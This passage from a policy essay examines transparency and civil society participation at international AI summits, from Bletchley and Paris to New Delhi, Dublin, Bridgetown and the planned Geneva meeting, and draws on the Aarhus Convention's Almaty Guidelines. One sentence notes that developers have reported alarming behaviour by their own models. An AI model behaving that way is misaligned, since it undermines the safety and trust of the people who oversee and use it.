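Releasing a record after a delay helps historians more than voters. The Federal Reserve's five-year delay, applied to Bletchley, would keep the record closed until November 2028, more than four years after Sunak left office. Officials may also avoid creating a record. Sweden has had a constitutional right of access to official documents since the eighteenth century, and its officials have developed a habit of settling things orally. One critic said that Swedes had the right "to examine empty cabinets". When a Swedish commission investigated the country's secret cooperation with NATO during the Cold War, it had to go to London for some of the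 most important documents. A sound recording of the whole session would make it harder to keep discussions off the record, though participants could still discuss sensitive matters in the corridor.

A host could combine several of these arrangements by admitting reporters under the Chatham House Rule, publishing its reasons the next day and releasing the recording later. The executive could then make her offer without being named in the next day's papers, and the reporters could point out if the official summary omitted the offer.

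## Seats for civil society

Unions, charities and rights groups protesting about AI summits have often complained both that the host invited the wrong people and that it chose the wrong subject.

### What the letters asked for

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories included union confederations from the United States and Europe, Amnesty International, Privacy International and Consumers International, according to Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*.

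The full text of the letter, which the TUC published, has twelve short paragraphs. In the three about participation, the signatories complain that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and say these people must have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table". Five other paragraphs are about harms they wanted governments to tackle, such as dismissal by algorithm and biometric surveillance. The signatories make both complaints in one sentence, which calls the summit "a closed door event, overly focused on speculation" about remote risks. They didn't ask for a broadcast or a fuller record, so Sunak could have livestreamed every session without meeting their demands.

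Some of the people who did get in published their own statement on the first day. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* attributed it to 11 organisations, but CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) lists twelve signatories, seven organisations and five individuals. Nearly all of the statement is about regulation. The signatories wanted laws requiring independent testing, legal liability for harm and stronger powers for regulators. Only the last paragraph is about access. In it, they wrote that the host had invited few civil society groups and that their own views were "the perspectives of a limited few", which makes it hard for a host to cite their attendance as proof of wide representation. They were all based in Britain and the United States, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023).

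The complaints about who could attend and what the summit covered are independent. Sunak could have invited ten unions to discuss only catastrophic risk, or asked officials to discuss dismissal by algorithm in private. The letter's view that frontier risks are remote looks weaker now that developers have reported alarming behaviour by their own models. But a union that misjudged those risks in 2023 would still have had a claim to speak for its members.

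Before the Paris summit, the French think tank Renaissance Numérique started a call for better access. *Global AI governance* (2025) asked organisers to open up and publish their process for selecting civil society participants, respond to contributions, and help fund groups with little money. Signatories included AlgorithmWatch, Wikimedia France and the director of Connected by Data. Five days before the summit, the signatories still didn't know which groups would attend or on what terms.

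### The guest list at Bletchley

A week after Bletchley, an MP suggested to Emran Mian, a senior official in the British technology department, that some organisations had felt left out. Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that some of the reporting was "probably slightly overdone". He spent much of his answer on the choice of subject, calling the supposed split between groups worried about present harms and groups worried about existential risk "massively oversold".

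Matt Clifford told the same hearing that one presentation had covered bias, showing a model that gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class. This is a fair reply to the charge that the summit ignored present harms, but it doesn't answer the unions, which might have wanted to comment on that demonstration.

On access, Mian pointed to the published guest list. The UK government listed 46 bodies under "Academia and civil society" and 40 under industry, but not all of the 46 were civil society groups. Seventeen were universities or parts of universities, including Oxford University and two of its departments. The 46 also included the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which is an intergovernmental body. Cohere for AI was the research arm of Cohere, a company on the industry list. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency,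 then chaired by Matt Clifford, is part of the British state.

The list contains no trade unions or consumer organisations, though it does include a few groups that campaign for people's rights, such as the Algorithmic Justice League and the Center for Democracy & Technology. Mian was right that the groups didn't all share one view of AI risk, but the list still leaves out most of the people with a stake in AI.

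The host's separate guest list for the second day was not limited to governments and companies. It included Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute. In her speech, she warned ministers and executives that a handful of companies were gaining too much power through their control of data, computing and talent, and described herself as "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room" (Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*).

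### Paris promised more

According to the think tank Renaissance Numérique, the French organisers had said several times that they wanted their summit to be "as inclusive as possible". They held a public consultation beforehand, which the think tank thought showed the value of involving civil society. They also set up a steering committee and working groups that included people from outside government. Hickok and colleagues called the effect of these bodies "variable".

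Critics were harsher about the summit itself. In DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025), Konstantinos Komaitis wrote that civil society groups had found it extremely difficult to get a ticket. He reported that governments didn't deal directly with other participants on the first day and met behind closed doors on the second. He described the final statement as the product of "government-only input". Amnesty International (2025) called the participation of civil society and human rights activists in the main agenda "wholly inadequate". It also criticised the organisers for not helping activists who needed visas to enter France, particularly those from poorer countries.

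The organisers and their critics may both have been right, because they were describing different stages. An autumn consultation can influence which subjects a summit covers, while officials still write the declaration alone in February. Governments could then call the summit's approach open and inclusive, as they did in the Paris statement, even if no outside group had seen a draft. Renaissance Numérique's proposed duty to respond would have let contributors check what the organisers did with their suggestions.

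### Would seats make a summit more legitimate?

The argument for giving civil society a seat has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have more reason to accept a decision if they, or someone who can properly speak for them, helped to make it.
2. AI summits make decisions that affect people for whom the governments and companies present don't adequately speak.
3. Civil society groups can speak for some of those people.
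4. A summit therefore gains legitimacy by giving such groups a part in its decisions.

A minister would probably reject the second premise, arguing that an elected government already speaks for its public. That is a good reply on many subjects, but governments also use AI on their own citizens. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group said in 2023 that British public bodies were already exposing people to errors and bias through automated decisions. The government is an interested party here, and a claimant whose benefits an algorithm has stopped might reasonably want someone else to speak for her. The minister's reply also doesn't cover people whose governments weren't invited, though a seat for their government would help them more than a seat for a charity.

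One objection to the third premise is that nobody elected these groups. How much this matters depends on the group. The TUC's 48 member unions have 5.5 million members, who can vote their leaders out. A rights charity with no members can't claim that mandate, so its case for a seat has to rest on what it knows. An example of contributing knowledge comes from IPEN, a network that campaigns against toxic chemicals. IPEN (2025) reports supplying independent scientific data to the committee that evaluates chemicals for the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants. If that data was good, it improved the committee's decisions regardless of whom IPEN represented.

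Chief executives are unelected too, but a host has a separate reason to invite them, since only a company can promise to have its own models tested. A company attends as a party to the agreement, so its presence doesn't settle whether a rights group should attend too.

The host usually chooses the groups, which is more worrying. It can pick those least likely to embarrass it, then cite their presence as evidence of openness, making the summit look more legitimate than it is. Groups could avoid this by electing their own delegates, or the host could publish its criteria and tell rejected applicants why they failed. Neither would remove the influence of money. Even the large civil society event that the Global Network Initiative helped to run in New Delhi had Google and Amazon among its sponsors.

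Hosts also worry that more participants will slow agreement. Giving each one a veto would do so, but a right to speak adds much less delay. Ten groups speaking for three minutes each take half an hour. The Irish Times (2025) reported that non-governmental groups at the UN climate conferences largely observe and lobby national delegations, and that only states can vote. An AI summit could admit civil society groups on the same terms without increasing the number of governments that have to agree.

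The experiments on secrecy don't show whether giving civil society seats would make the public more willing to accept the result. In the Swedish school experiment, student representatives took part in every version of the conference, and the German researchers varied how secret the negotiations were, not who attended them. A host that invites unions mainly to improve its poll ratings may therefore see no improvement.

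### Speaking without deciding

A seat at a summit may bring little influence. Vidushi Marda said at Bletchley that even delegates in the room couldn't see how the important decisions were made. Hickok and colleagues, writing for the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi, found after four summits that hosts increasingly invited civil society groups to speak on panels but kept them out of setting the agenda and making decisions. In New Delhi, they wrote, the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted", and the host could withdraw them, as it did on the day the leaders came.

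The same two organisations did report some influence in New Delhi. They lobbied the Indian government for almost a year and contributed to two expert groups it had set up for the summit. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities*, this helped shape voluntary commitments by companies on AI that works in many languages. Organisations have a reason to overstate their influence, but this claim is specific and the timing is plausible. The commitments were probably easier to win than a restriction on companies would have been. The two organisations seem to have had more effect through months of work on a narrow subject than through anything they said during the summit week.

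Their side event also gave them some access to officials, though perhaps not to those drafting the declaration. Of about 360 participants whose backgrounds they recorded, 144 came from civil society, 46 from governments and 37 from industry.

No civil society organisation was on the agenda of an AI summit in Dublin in October 2026. The Irish government organised the summit during Ireland's presidency of the Council of the European Union, and it was not part of the AI summit series. Carolan (2026), in *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out*, counted 45 speaking slots on the official agenda a few days beforehand. Companies and business groups had 37. Three European commissioners, the Irish prime minister and three other Irish ministers had seven. The last went to a trade unionist, whom the organisers added after Irish unions complained publicly in July. A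 panel on AI in health had four companies but no patients' representative.

The unions' complaint got them onto the programme, but their speaker had to share ten minutes on the future of work with an employers' group. If the two speakers divided the time equally, he had five minutes at an event for about 1,500 people. Meanwhile, his union helped to organise a two-day counter-summit. The organisers could truthfully say that they had included a union, so counting the groups present is a poor way to measure participation.

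### Do written rules help?

Environmental diplomacy has the most detailed rules on what outside groups may expect. The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives people rights to environmental information and a say in environmental decisions. In 2005 its member governments adopted the Almaty Guidelines, which extend these principles to international meetings (UNECE, *Promoting the Application of the Principles of the Aarhus Convention*).

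The guidelines cover most of what the letter-writers wanted from AI summits:

- Organisers should admit the public concerned at every relevant stage, unless they have a reasonable basis for exclusion under clearly stated standards.
- They may limit numbers when this is "necessary and unavoidable for practical reasons", but must select participants by clear and objective criteria.
- Participants should be able to see the relevant documents, circulate written statements and speak.
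- They should have this chance while "options are still open".
- Decision-makers should take due account of what participants contribute, and organisers should promote openness about the effect it had.

Under these standards, a host could still have limited Bletchley to 150 people because the venue was small. But it would have had to publish its selection criteria and announce who was coming earlier than the day before.

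The guidelines are not binding, and governments are to apply them "to the extent appropriate". They cover only environmental forums, not AI summits. But they don't seem unworkable. When the convention's officials asked other international bodies for comments, the secretariat of the UN biodiversity treaty replied that its rules and practices already broadly met the requirements (UNECE, 2007).

Other negotiators have been less careful. IPEN, which had an interest in being admitted, complained that numerous closed meetings at the fifth round of talks on a plastics treaty excluded civil society without any justification. The guidelines gave IPEN a definite standard to cite, while campaigners at Bletchley could say only that the host's choices were unfair. Rules also need funding. When the Aarhus governments discussed funding in June 2026, most still didn't pay what they owed, according to EEB's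 *Aarhus Convention* (2026), an article from a federation of European environmental groups.

Governments, companies, academics and civil society met in Geneva for two days in July 2026 for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Non-governmental groups could comment beforehand and attend under published accreditation rules. MAP-AI's *Oral Input into the Informal Stakeholder Consultation* (2026) records one such comment, from March. Accreditation doesn't oblige governments to respond to what the groups tell them. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before, allAfrica (2026) reported.

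A UN summit can also be small. The UN and Barbados co-hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026 and expected about 150 participants, as many as attended Bletchley. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) listed ministers, industry leaders, heads of AI safety institutes and members of a UN scientific panel among those expected, but mentioned no civil society groups. Some may have attended anyway, in person or online.

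The Bridgetown summit did more for small states. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained that they often had no chance to give their view of rules that affect them, and one of them co-hosted this summit. Its call to action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A meeting can therefore include many more countries without much widening the kinds of people who attend. The organisers had not planned to negotiate a text, so groups that were not admitted at least did not miss any bargaining over wording that day.

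### Proposals for Geneva

After the New Delhi summit, *From Delhi to Geneva*, by the Global Network Initiative and its partner in Delhi, made ten proposals for the UN dialogue and the next summit. Several directly address complaints about earlier hosts. Organisers would hold regular consultations on a published timetable and pay for travel and visa support. Working groups or steering committees would let outsiders contribute to both the agenda and the drafting of the outcome. Organisers would also publish the written submissions and summarise how these had informed the final decisions. Another proposal was to check progress on past commitments before announcing new ones. Hickok and colleagues also wanted governments, companies and civil society to deliberate together in "mingled tracks" instead of meeting separately.

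Working groups alone might change little, since Paris had them and critics still accused governments of writing the statement by themselves. The published summaries would be harder to ignore. Suppose a union proposes that companies consult workers before introducing AI that monitors them, and the Swiss organisers leave this out of the draft. If the organisers have to publish a reason, the union can challenge it, and reporters can ask ministers whether they agree with it. Governments would still decide what to sign and could negotiate the final wording in private.

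Timing would matter as much as procedure. The next UN dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, about a month before the Geneva summit. Switzerland could present a draft there to groups already accredited by the UN, but a month would leave little time for changes if governments have settled most of the text by then. A consultation early in 2027 would be closer to the Almaty standard. Switzerland's decisions will apply only to its own summit unless governments agree on rules for the whole series. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will host the 2028 summit, according to Hickok and colleagues.
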